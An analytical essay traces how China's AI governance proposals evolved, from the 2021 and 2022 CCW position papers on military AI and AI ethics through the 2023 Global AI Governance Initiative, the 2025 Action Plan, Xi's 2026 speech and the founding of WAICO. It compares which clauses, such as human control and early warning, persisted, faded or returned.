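# From China's 2021 and 2022 AI position papers to its later global AI governance proposals: what persisted, what sharpened and what faded

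## What did China commit itself to in the 2021 and 2022 papers?

Since December 2021 the Chinese government has published a series of proposals on how states should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The first two went to a United Nations forum on weapons, and one of those two is about war. The later ones mostly concern AI in general and the share that developing countries should have in it. The main documents, in order of date, are these:

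- 13 December 2021: China submits a position paper on *Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2021 paper) to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).
- 16 November 2022: China submits a second paper to the same forum, on *Strengthening Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2022 paper).
- October 2023: China publishes the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (the 2023 Initiative).
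- July 2024: the UN General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311 (the 2024 resolution), a Chinese proposal on capacity-building, which means helping developing countries to acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI.
- April 2025: China sends the UN a document on military AI in response to General Assembly resolution 79/239 (the 2025 military submission).
- 26 July 2025: China publishes the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai (the 2025 Action Plan).
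- July 2026: the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese proposal, comes into being in Shanghai.

### The forum

The CCW, a treaty against weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, entered into force in December 1983. The convention holds only general provisions, and its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. One protocol bans blinding laser weapons. States can add a protocol only if every party agrees, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*.

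A group of government experts meets under the treaty in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, which are roughly weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), most states want to delete the word "lethal" from the term, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on keeping it.

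China had already brought a paper on autonomous weapons to this forum's fifth review conference, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). The parties review the treaty every five years, and the sixth conference, which UNODA dates to 13 to 17 December 2021, gave China an occasion for a wider statement. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), writes that China promotes the expert group as the right venue because the major powers belong to it. Mako also notes that the consensus rule gives any state an effective veto. A government can therefore propose rules there with little risk of having to accept another state's.

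That accounts for the 2021 paper better than for the 2022 one, which is about the ethics of AI in general. Administrative habit may be part of the explanation. Li Song, who submitted both, was China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, and the Foreign Ministry keeps its page on *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, which includes civilian documents, under its Department of Arms Control. China (2025) still treated the two papers as a pair, naming both in a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting as part of its contribution to governing military AI.

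China's position papers are not binding, even on China. UNODA lists the 2021 paper as a working paper, alongside others from the Red Cross and the Holy See. The parties to the CCW would have to negotiate a protocol to make any of the paper's content law under that convention.

In seven of the 2021 paper's eight headings, China tells "countries" what they "need to" do, and the eighth begins with what "developed countries" should do. In the 2022 paper, 14 of the 17 sentences under the four headings start with "Governments should". When China speaks for itself, it mostly calls for things or opposes them, and it makes no specific promise about its own conduct under any of the twelve headings. But China is one of these countries, and by telling all the others what they need to do, it invites them to hold it to the same words. The papers contain commitments only in this political sense.

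### The 2021 paper

The 2021 paper has a preamble and eight paragraphs, each on one subject. The first two are about restraint between states. In the first, on strategic security, the paper says that countries, and "especially major countries", need to develop military AI prudently, "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and avoid miscalculation and escalation. In the second, on military policy, it says that they need to bear in mind that military AI "shall never be used as a tool to start a war" or to pursue hegemony. It assumes in the same sentence that countries will go on developing advanced weapons for their legitimate defence.

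The paragraph on law and ethics adds little to existing obligations. Under it, new weapons and methods of warfare need to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and countries should try to reduce collateral casualties. Countries should also observe "national or regional ethical norms", which in effect lets each state or region apply its own standard.

China uses its firmest language under technological security, the only one of the eight headings where the word "must" occurs. "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control", China writes, and countries must make efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time", meaning that a person can halt a weapon system while it is operating. China thus treats human control as a requirement but human suspension only as a goal. In the same paragraph, it demands restrictions on the military use of AI data. Megha Pardhi,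 an analyst of the Chinese military at the Takshashila Institution, doubted in Asia Times that anyone could apply this cleanly, because an army can use a model that was trained on civilian data.

On research and development, China asks for self-restraint and for "necessary human-machine interaction" over a weapon's whole life cycle. How much interaction is necessary depends on the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. Countries also need to regard the human "as the final subject of responsibility", meaning that a person, not the machine, has to answer for what the weapon does. Operators need training.

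On risk management, China calls for tiered and categorized regulation, meaning rules whose strictness depends on the type of system and its level of risk. It also says countries should avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences, and should limit the spread of military AI. Its goal for rule-making is a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus. The last paragraph, on international cooperation, says that rich countries should help poor ones govern AI, and that nobody should draw "ideological lines" or stretch the idea of national security to put up barriers to technology. The Centre for Asian Affairs' *Framing AI at the UN* (2026) identifies this theme, AI as an equaliser between developed and developing countries, as central to China's language at the UN.

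### The stock phrases

Both papers use many stock phrases from Chinese diplomacy. A "community with a shared future for mankind" is Beijing's name for the world order it favours, in which states treat their fortunes as linked and do not divide into blocs. "Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" means that all states help make the rules, carry them out and share the gains. In practice, this principle favours UN bodies over small groups of rich countries.

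"AI for good" and "people-centered" both mean that AI should serve human welfare. Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin told the press that the 2021 paper aimed to promote "AI for good", as Zhao (2021) reported in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*. Neither phrase comes with a test for whether a particular weapon or product complies. Their return in a later text is therefore evidence that the vocabulary lasted, but only weak evidence that any specific demand did.

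### The 2022 paper

The 2022 paper cites the 2021 paper selectively, describing it as a call to observe "national or regional ethical norms for AI". This was one of the softest clauses in the 2021 paper, and the citation omits that it concerned the development and use of weapon systems.

They do not reappear under any of the 2022 paper's four headings, which are regulation, research and development, use, and international cooperation. The regulation section covers ethics rules, accountability and early warning of risks. It repeats the call for tiered and categorized management, now for AI of any kind, and allows each government to build an ethical system that suits its national conditions. Under research and development, governments should require developers to discipline themselves, reduce bias, and make AI "verifiable, regulatable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy". The section on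 use covers privacy, evaluation before release, emergency mechanisms and compensation. It also has the only clause in either paper with the verb "prohibit", under which governments should prohibit AI that already violates laws, regulations, ethics or standards. In the section on international cooperation, China opposes "exclusive groups" and calls for an international agreement on AI ethics that respects different countries' practices. Zeng (2022), in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, takes "exclusive groups" to mean any "rich or ideological group or club" that would monopolize AI.

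The paper's introduction mentions national defence as one of several things that the misuse of AI could affect, according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022). That headline misstates the paper's subject, an understandable mistake given the venue. By then, China was addressing weapons through a separate channel. Three months earlier, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it had cited the 2021 paper and told the CCW expert group which autonomous weapons it would consider unacceptable.

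Much of the 2022 text has domestic origins. In September 2021, a state committee issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which require that AI always be under human control, allow people to terminate an AI system's operation at any time, and hold humans ultimately responsible. Zeng, a member of that committee, lists the norms among the Chinese documents that inspired the 2022 paper. The paper repeats the requirement of human control but omits the right to terminate.

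Side by side, the clauses of the two papers compare as follows.

| Subject | 2021 paper | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Weapon systems "must be under human control" | Developers should ensure that AI is "always under the control of humans" |
| Halting a system | Efforts to ensure human suspension at any time | No equivalent; emergency mechanisms for products and services |
| Responsibility | A human is the final bearer | Governments clarify the responsibilities of "AI-related entities" |
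| Humanitarian law | New weapons need to comply | No clause |
| Graded rules | For military AI | For AI in general |
| Premature use of risky technology | Countries should avoid it in military AI | Developers should avoid it in AI in general |
| Technology barriers | Oppose "ideological lines" and overstretched national security | Oppose "exclusive groups" and "malicious obstruction" |
| Final goal | A universal regime for military AI | An international agreement on AI ethics |

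### Human control of weapons and human control of AI

Any comparison with the later documents depends on the first row of the table. In 2021 China demanded human control of weapons, and in 2022 it demanded human control of all AI, whatever its purpose. The broader demand logically includes the narrower one, since a weapon that runs on AI is an AI system, but it loses most of what made the narrower one useful.

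On an ordinary reading of the 2022 paper, an armed drone that an officer launches and that then picks its own targets within an assigned area is under human control, because it follows its instructions and its makers can update or withdraw it. Whether it is under human control as a weapon depends on who decides on a particular attack and who can stop it, a question the 2021 paper at least raises. The 2022 sentence appears in a passage about developers' self-discipline, and a laboratory could satisfy it without any rule on what commanders do with the product. A later Chinese text that repeats the general demand for human control therefore does not show that the demand about weapons is still in force.

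Neither paper defines control. Zeng, describing the 2022 paper, wrote that AI should remain under "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. Mako defines the term as requiring human judgment over functions such as the choice of targets. It does not appear under any of the twelve headings, so China asked for human control without committing itself to that standard.

### First reactions to the 2021 paper

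Li Song presented the 2021 paper as China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW, Xinhua reported. "Countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems," Li told the conference, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare, China tells UN weapons review*. A People's Daily commentary, published in China Daily as *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), made it plain that this meant the United States, which it accused of treating military AI as a means to keep its hegemony. The commentary also said the paper aimed to prevent AI from becoming the decision-maker in the use of weapons, but the paper's text does not include that aim.

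Some readers outside China were unimpressed. Pardhi thought that Beijing wanted to look responsible and perhaps feared that it could not catch up with its rivals. Pardhi argued that blanket regulation is impossible because AI is many technologies, most of them with civilian uses, and that the proposal's caveats "might in effect render it meaningless". Pardhi also saw similarities to nuclear diplomacy in the word "proliferation" and in the line about never starting a war, which resembles a no-first-use pledge. The second similarity is loose, because a no-first-use pledge rules out using a weapon first even after a war has begun, and China proposed nothing like that for AI.

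The technology site The Next Web called China's paper "gibberish" in *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021). It objected that China had said nothing about restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves.

The criticism is right on its main point. The paper does not ban any weapon, and the words "lethal" and "autonomous" do not appear in it. It also sets no deadline, reporting duty or means of verification. But The Next Web quoted only the clause on law and ethics and left out the one on technological security, which is the best counterargument in the text. Requiring human control of weapon systems is a restriction of a sort, because it makes a weapon that no human controls unacceptable.

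How restrictive these commitments are depends on terms that China left undefined. It did not say which weapon systems are "relevant", or whether a person must approve each attack or may only supervise. A weapon that finds and strikes targets on its own, while an operator watches and can stop it, arguably satisfies every clause on human control in the 2021 paper.

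## How much of the two papers returned in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative?

China's next major proposal on AI, the 2023 Initiative, hardly mentions weapons and leaves those terms undefined. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the Third Belt and Road Forum* (2023), Xi devoted two sentences to the Initiative, under the fifth of eight steps for Belt and Road cooperation. The ministry's English page with its full text is dated 20 October.

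ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks after China submitted the 2022 paper, was probably the main trigger for the Initiative. Kong (2025), in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, writes that the chatbot's spread made the demand for global rules more urgent and led to a series of international AI summits. Kong adds that China uses its own platforms, such as the Belt and Road, to build consensus on AI governance. On the day of the launch, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson gave a similar motive, describing the Initiative as a response to "universal concerns over AI development and governance" (China Daily, *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development*). The spokesperson also tied it to three of Xi's broader programmes, the Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives.

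### The clauses that came back

The Initiative has a short preamble and eleven proposals. The eighth, on ethics, is almost entirely a reworking of the 2022 paper. In 2022 China asked governments to give priority to ethics, set up accountability mechanisms, clarify who is responsible for what, protect the rights of all groups and answer ethical concerns promptly. The Initiative keeps all five requests in the same order. It adds two in the middle, for ethical guidelines and a system of ethics review, both taken from the next sentence of the 2022 paper.

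The closest matches between the Initiative and the two papers are these:

| Subject | Earlier paper | 2023 Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2022: "give priority to ethics" | "put ethics first" |
| Accountability | 2022: "responsibilities and power boundaries of AI-related entities" | "responsibilities and power boundaries for entities related to AI" |
| Human control of AI | 2022: "always under the control of humans" | "always remains under human control" |
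| Traceability | 2022: "verifiable, regulatable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy" | "trustworthy AI technologies that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced" |
| Graded rules | 2022: "agile governance and tiered and categorized management" | "agile governance" and "tiered and category-based management" |
| Blocs | 2022: "exclusive groups and malicious obstruction" | "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries" |
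| Ideology | 2021: "drawing ideological lines" | "drawing ideological lines" |
| Military AI | 2021: "in a prudent and responsible manner" | "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

In the row on human control of AI, the role of governments changed. In 2022 China wrote that governments should *require* developers to keep AI under human control. In 2023 it wrote that developers should do so, a demand just as broad, but no longer called on governments to enforce it.

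Some of this language is older than either paper. In June 2019, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee set out eight principles for China's own AI sector in *新一代人工智能治理原则* (principles for governing a new generation of AI). One was "agile governance", which means revising rules quickly as the technology changes. The same document contains, almost word for word in Chinese, the Initiative's opening demand that AI should aim at the common well-being of humanity, on condition that it protects social security and respects human rights and interests. China's diplomats could therefore draw on domestic policy as well as the two UN papers, and a phrase that appears in 2022 and again in 2023 may have entered both texts from there.

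### What came from the military paper

The Initiative draws less on the 2021 paper than on the 2022 one, but it does so from the preamble onward. In 2021 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that peace and development faced many challenges, and that countries should embrace "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security and seek consensus through dialogue to prevent "serious harms or even disasters" from military AI. The second paragraph of the Initiative opens with the same sequence of ideas, but the purpose is now for AI to benefit humanity. China also added a demand for equal emphasis on development and security.

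The clause against blocs takes "drawing ideological lines" from the 2021 paper and "exclusive groups" from the 2022 one. China left out its 2021 complaint about "overstretching the notion of national security".

The Initiative has only one sentence on military AI, at the end of its third proposal. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to developing and using AI in the military field. In the 2021 paper, the equivalent words introduced a list of things to avoid, such as seeking absolute military advantage and escalating conflicts. The Initiative omits this list, so it gives states little guidance on what prudence requires. The Chinese government (2022) had also used this wording in its working paper on autonomous weapons, where it also demanded that weapons comply with international humanitarian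 law.

The Initiative contains neither that demand nor the 2021 paper's requirement of human control of weapons, but China had not withdrawn them. Six weeks after the launch, a journalist asked the Defence Ministry about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit military AI. Spokesman Wu Qian cited the Initiative and both papers, repeated the call for prudence and added that weapon systems should always remain under human control, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023). China evidently considered the military sentence a minor part of the Initiative. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson's launch-day list of "core components" included neither that sentence nor human control of AI. When the Chinese government described the Initiative in its 2025 military submission, it cited only the military sentence.

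### Changes of policy and changes of translation

The official English version of the Initiative is milder than the Chinese in several places. Anyone who compares only the English texts will see softening that did not occur in the Chinese, and will miss one borrowing from the 2021 paper. The Chinese wording below is from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023).

China's tone on obstructing other countries' technology did not soften between 2022 and the 2023 Initiative, although the English text dropped the word "malicious". In 2022 China opposed "malicious obstruction", and the English Initiative opposes only obstruction. The Chinese text has 恶意, "maliciously", in that clause and again in the next sentence, on cutting off the global AI supply chain.

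The Initiative's clause on disinformation borrows from the 2021 paper. In the English text, China opposes "using AI technologies" to manipulate public opinion, interfere in other countries' affairs and endanger their sovereignty. In the Chinese text, it opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) to do so. The 2021 paper opposed undermining other countries' sovereignty and territorial security "by using advantages in AI technology". China seems to have taken this sentence about military power, removed the reference to territory and added propaganda. The Chinese wording also applies to fewer countries, since only those ahead in AI have an advantage to abuse.

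The Initiative drops the 2021 paper's word "humanitarian" from its reference to international law in both the Chinese and the English. The Chinese asks countries to comply with (遵守) the relevant international laws, although the English verb, "respect", sounds weaker than the 2021 paper's "comply with". The English asks suppliers of AI to abide strictly by the laws of the countries they sell to. The Chinese also asks them to accept those countries' jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖), which is a heavier obligation because it means answering to foreign courts and regulators.

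The sentence that begins "We call on all countries" in the Initiative's English text begins "We reiterate" (我们重申) in the Chinese. The Chinese wording therefore presents the appeal for shared information, joint risk prevention and common standards as an existing position, and the two papers indicate that it was.

### What was new in 2023

Neither paper contains anything like China's 2023 request that AI suppliers respect the sovereignty and laws of their customers' countries. As worded, the request applies to exporters of every nationality. A Chinese company selling a chatbot in Europe would have to follow European privacy law, and an American company selling one in China would have to follow Chinese censorship rules. The companion clause on disinformation and interference also covers a new subject, though its wording may draw on the 2021 paper.

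The 2021 paper warned against the misuse of weapon systems without saying by whom. In 2023 China warned against the misuse of any kind of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had raised the danger from terrorists and extremists at a Security Council meeting that July (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*).

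The call to share AI under open-source terms was new in these international texts but not in Chinese policy. Zhang told the Council that open source was among the basic principles of the 2017 national AI plan. The objection to supply-chain barriers was partly new. The 2021 paper had called for removing "man-made barriers" in science and technology, and in 2023 China added that countries create them through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

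China also supported discussions within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but it promised nothing beyond that support. The two papers had called for a "universal international regime" for military AI and an international agreement on AI ethics. Both of these could consist of rules alone, while an institution would also need members, staff and a budget.

Smaller additions include climate change and biodiversity as uses for AI, the use of AI to guard against AI's own risks, and more "representation and voice" for developing countries. One change in the wording on aid favours China. In 2021 China wrote that *developed* countries should help developing ones strengthen their capacity to govern AI, but the Initiative does not specify who should provide this help.

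### The precautions that went missing

Three clauses of the 2022 paper have no equivalent in the Initiative. In 2022 China told governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios", to build an early warning mechanism for ethical risks, and to make developers avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences. The last clause was also in the 2021 paper, where it applied to military AI. In the 2022 paper it came directly before the words on human control of AI, in the same sentence, but China kept only the words on human control in the Initiative. Lack of space cannot explain the omission, because the Initiative also mentions biodiversity.

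The precautions dropped out of the Initiative while Chinese officials were still calling for them elsewhere. In July 2023, three months before the launch, Zhang asked the Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms". He also wanted humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and leading companies to avoid developing or using technologies with serious negative consequences. In March 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that "brakes should be checked before setting off", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024).

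In their place, the Initiative includes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". This is more practical than an instruction to think about the worst case, and the 2022 paper has no such system, although it does ask for evaluation before use. But testing only sorts systems by how dangerous they are, and the Initiative does not ask developers to hold back, as the clause on premature use did.

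### A different audience

The most likely explanation is the difference in audience. Both papers went to arms-control diplomats, who work on what weapons might do and how to restrain them, and warnings about worst cases are routine at their meetings. At the Belt and Road Forum, Xi spoke to presidents and prime ministers from Argentina, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia, Hungary and elsewhere, and to UN Secretary-General António Guterres. More than 150 countries had by then signed Belt and Road cooperation documents. Many of these governments had little AI to restrain and wanted more of it, so they would have had much more to gain from a promise of equal rights to develop AI than from an appeal to avoid premature use.

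The United States is a party to the CCW, but the Foreign Ministry's list of leading guests at the forum includes no American official and no serving leader of any G7 country. China has since taken the Initiative to other development forums, including the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, where it submitted the text in November 2025 as *Contribution by China* (2025). But the Foreign Ministry still lists the Initiative beside the 2022 paper on the AI page of its Department of Arms Control.

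### An answer to Washington or a bid for inclusive rules?

Many of the Initiative's clauses can be read as a reply to the United States. Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's speech. The second round came too late to have prompted the Initiative, but China had had a year to consider the first. The clause on supply chains and "unilateral coercive measures" fits this reading best. Xi made the same complaint in the launch speech, where he said China opposes unilateral sanctions, decoupling and supply chain disruption.

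The clause on exclusive groups fits too. In July, Zhang had accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs", maliciously obstructing others and creating technological barriers in pursuit of technological hegemony. The Initiative repeats most of these charges without attributing them to any country. A 2023 report from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made the case at greater length. It argued that the United States was gathering Western states into new bodies that shut China out, and gave the Global Partnership on AI, first proposed by France and Canada, as an example. The Chinese government's submission on a UN digital compact, *中国关于全球数字治理有关问题的立场*, likewise links "ideological lines" to bloc politics and confrontation between camps.

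The dates weaken this reading somewhat. China was already objecting to drawing ideological lines in December 2021, ten months before the chip controls, so that objection cannot have begun as a response to them. Only the supply-chain clause is both new in 2023 and plainly about trade.

Others take the Initiative as a sincere attempt to let more countries write the rules. Zhang Dongdong (2024), in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, an article on Xi's three earlier initiatives and AI, argues that China's approach makes up for global deficits in development, security and relations between civilizations, which Zhang blames partly on Western ideas of governance. This argument is close to the official line, and Zhang teaches at a school of Marxism, so the article is better evidence of how China wants the policy understood than of why China adopted it. The Initiative's text is firmer support for this reading,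 since it includes equal rights to AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", a greater voice for developing countries, assistance to them, open-source sharing and an institution under the UN, where those countries are the majority.

The best evidence of sincerity would be a clause that disadvantages China. Accepting foreign jurisdiction over exported AI comes closest, since China was itself an exporter, but the English version omits that obligation. Open-source sharing and aid would require China to spend money or give up some of its technological lead, and China attached no amount or date to either. Consensus-based decisions protect China from any rule it dislikes, as they do in the CCW.

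I find it easier to combine the two readings than to choose between them. China had a grievance against American controls, and involving more countries in making the rules would help it air that grievance and find allies. Its offer to developing countries could still be sincere. China also continued to take part in Western-led meetings. Two weeks after launching the initiative, it attended the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park, as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying later pointed out in Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025).

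## What did the proposals of 2024 to 2026 keep, add and leave out?

China next proposed a resolution at the UN General Assembly, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, with US support. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said China was "very appreciative" of the American role, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. But Fu also used the occasion to attack a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

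The Assembly resolves to bridge the AI divides between and within countries, and above all to raise the technological capabilities of developing ones, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). The resolution calls for "human-centered" AI development, a principle that appears near the top of Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, a milder form of China's usual complaint about technology barriers.

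The Assembly handled the resolution as a civilian matter, under an agenda item on the economic, social and related fields. The resolution went straight to the full Assembly, so the disarmament committee had no part in it. Its adoption therefore doesn't indicate how much support China had for its ideas on weapons.

### How one line became an agenda

The 2021 paper's one line on this subject asked only for help with governing AI. By 2024 the help was no longer mainly about governance. Regulating AI takes lawyers, inspectors and testing laboratories, but the resolution also covers having the technology itself. The 2025 Action Plan lists "innovation, application, and governance" in that order.

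The proposals also changed who was expected to help. The 2021 paper placed the duty on "developed countries", a group in which China does not count itself. The 2025 Action Plan encourages "leading countries in AI" to take concrete actions, and that group clearly includes China. In July 2026 Xi promised specific help from China, making this one of the few Chinese demands on other countries that became a quantified promise by China itself.

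Two shorter documents followed the resolution in 2024. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), dated 4 July, calls for developing AI while ensuring "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All followed on 27 September, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China and Zambia also hosted a high-level UN meeting on bridging AI divides (UN Web TV, *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*), and they chair a group of about 80 countries and UN entities on AI capacity-building. China introduced the 2024 resolution, and its sponsors far outnumbered the group's members, although Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, writes that the group tabled it.

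### The 2025 Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Formally it came from the World AI Conference and its high-level meeting, which may be why several of Beijing's set phrases, such as the community with a shared future, do not appear. The text, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has thirteen points:

- **Growth and use (points 1 to 5, and 9).** These cover innovation, AI in industry, farming, health care and schools, clean power and data centres, open-source communities, and the use of AI by public bodies.
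- **Data, energy and standards (points 6 to 8).** China wants lawful but free flows of data, standards for the energy and water that AI consumes, and more work through bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union.
- **Safety (point 10).** This holds most of what remains of the 2022 paper.
- **Institutions and aid (points 11 to 13).** The UN is to be the "main channel", rich and poor countries are to cooperate on capacity-building, and companies and think tanks are to keep talking across borders.

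Point 10 keeps tiered and categorized management, data protection and the 2023 Initiative's idea of a system for testing risks. It also keeps traceability, now as a way to prevent misuse of AI services. It restores an emergency response to AI risks, which the 2022 paper proposed for products and services but the Initiative omitted. But the wording on tiered management is weaker than in 2022, when China wrote that governments "should" carry it out. In the 2025 text, countries "need to explore" it, along with traceability.

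Point 2 of the plan, which encourages "bold experimentation and exploration", contrasts most with the early papers and their clause against premature use. The two are compatible in principle, since a developer can experiment boldly in a laboratory and still be slow to release the result, but the plan does not repeat the clause.

It also drops the complaints about ideological lines, exclusive groups and coercive measures, with only a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" in their place. The warning about terrorists is gone too.

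### Human control disappears for a while

The plan never mentions military AI or says that AI should stay under human control. Its preamble calls for "safety and controllability" instead. It also repeats, in the same order, the four qualities listed in the Shanghai Declaration a year earlier.

Controllability is a looser idea because it describes a property of the system without specifying who controls it, which could be a user, a company or the state. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the Chinese term, 可控, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that reliably follows censorship rules is controllable in the political sense.

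The plan's omission of military AI probably doesn't mark a retreat on the subject. China had sent the UN its 2025 military submission only three months earlier, and rules on weapons would be odd in a plan about data centres and school curricula. The 2023 Initiative did include a sentence on military AI, but the Initiative was a general statement of policy, while the plan is closer to a work programme.

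The plan's purpose is a weaker reason for leaving out the demand for human control of AI. The demand would have fitted easily in point 10, which is about safety, and the plan also covers water efficiency and the sharing of technical documentation. But China kept the demand when it resubmitted the Initiative to the UN that November, so it does not seem to have abandoned it.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

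At the same conference a year later, in a keynote on 17 July 2026 titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This passage falls under a heading that says AI should be "secure and controllable", so Xi treated human control as one of the things that controllability requires. On this usage, the 2025 wording was incomplete but did not conflict with the call for human control.

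Two clauses that the Initiative had dropped returned with it: the call for early warning, and the complaint about "overstretching the national security concept".

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan | Xi, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | "always remains under human control" | "safety and controllability" | "always under human control" |
| Early warning | None | Risk assessment, but no early warning | Early warning systems |
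| Graded rules | Tiered management | Tiered management, to be explored | None |
| Overstretched national security | None | None | Opposed |
| Who helps developing countries | Not specified | "leading countries in AI" | China, with 5,000 training places |
| The UN | Discussions there on a new institution | "main channel" | "important role" |
| Military AI | One sentence | None | None |

Xi added a call to "forestall loss of control", which appears in none of the earlier texts. Arcesati describes it as Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI in particular; in January, Xi had raised it in a closed Politburo session about future technologies in general. Arcesati is cautious about reading the call as concern about AI systems that escape their makers, and points to an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal. The essay leans towards a wider meaning, that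 people should keep their own judgment and power in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, in the same forum, thinks that Beijing took such risks less seriously while Chinese models lagged, and has begun to change now that they are approaching the frontier. Lu adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

The demand has since become routine. Sun (2026) repeated it in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, delivered in August at a UN event in Xi'an, and justified it with reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure. Sun, who coordinates AI affairs at the Foreign Ministry, also called the UN the main channel again, so Xi's milder phrase probably didn't demote the UN. Neither his speech nor Xi's mentions weapons, so the demand that returned in 2026 was the general one from 2022, not the one about weapons from 2021.

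### WAICO

The day before Xi spoke, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement to found WAICO in Shanghai. Li Qiang had proposed the organization along with the Action Plan. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

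Xi said that WAICO "has come into being", which was true politically but not yet in law, because the agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China was the first to ratify it. Its legislature did so on 6 November, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: making human-centric AI available to all, widening cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, closing the AI divide, and dealing with AI's risks together. Under Article 3, WAICO will match supply with demand among its members, help with capacity-building, align national strategies, rules and technical standards, support open source, and work with other organizations. Article 3 also limits WAICO to the civilian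 domain.

China therefore has its own AI organization, but that organization cannot take up the regime for military AI that China called for in 2021. Excluding military AI may have made it easier for states with their own armies and rivalries to join. It also means that an increase in membership is not evidence of more support for China's position on weapons.

The voting rules are less restrictive than those China defends in Geneva. WAICO's Council, made up of the members, tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership, so with 29 members, fewer than half could pass a decision. China probably risks little by giving up its usual veto here, since it is the host and founder and its main rivals are not members.

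WAICO differs somewhat from the institution that China described in 2023, which was to come out of discussions within the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization", and its link to the UN is its function, under Article 3, of promoting convergence with the UN process. Meanwhile the UN set up two bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. China backed both in the Action Plan. But Magliveras points out that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding law, and thinks that WAICO might, if its members agreed on binding principles.

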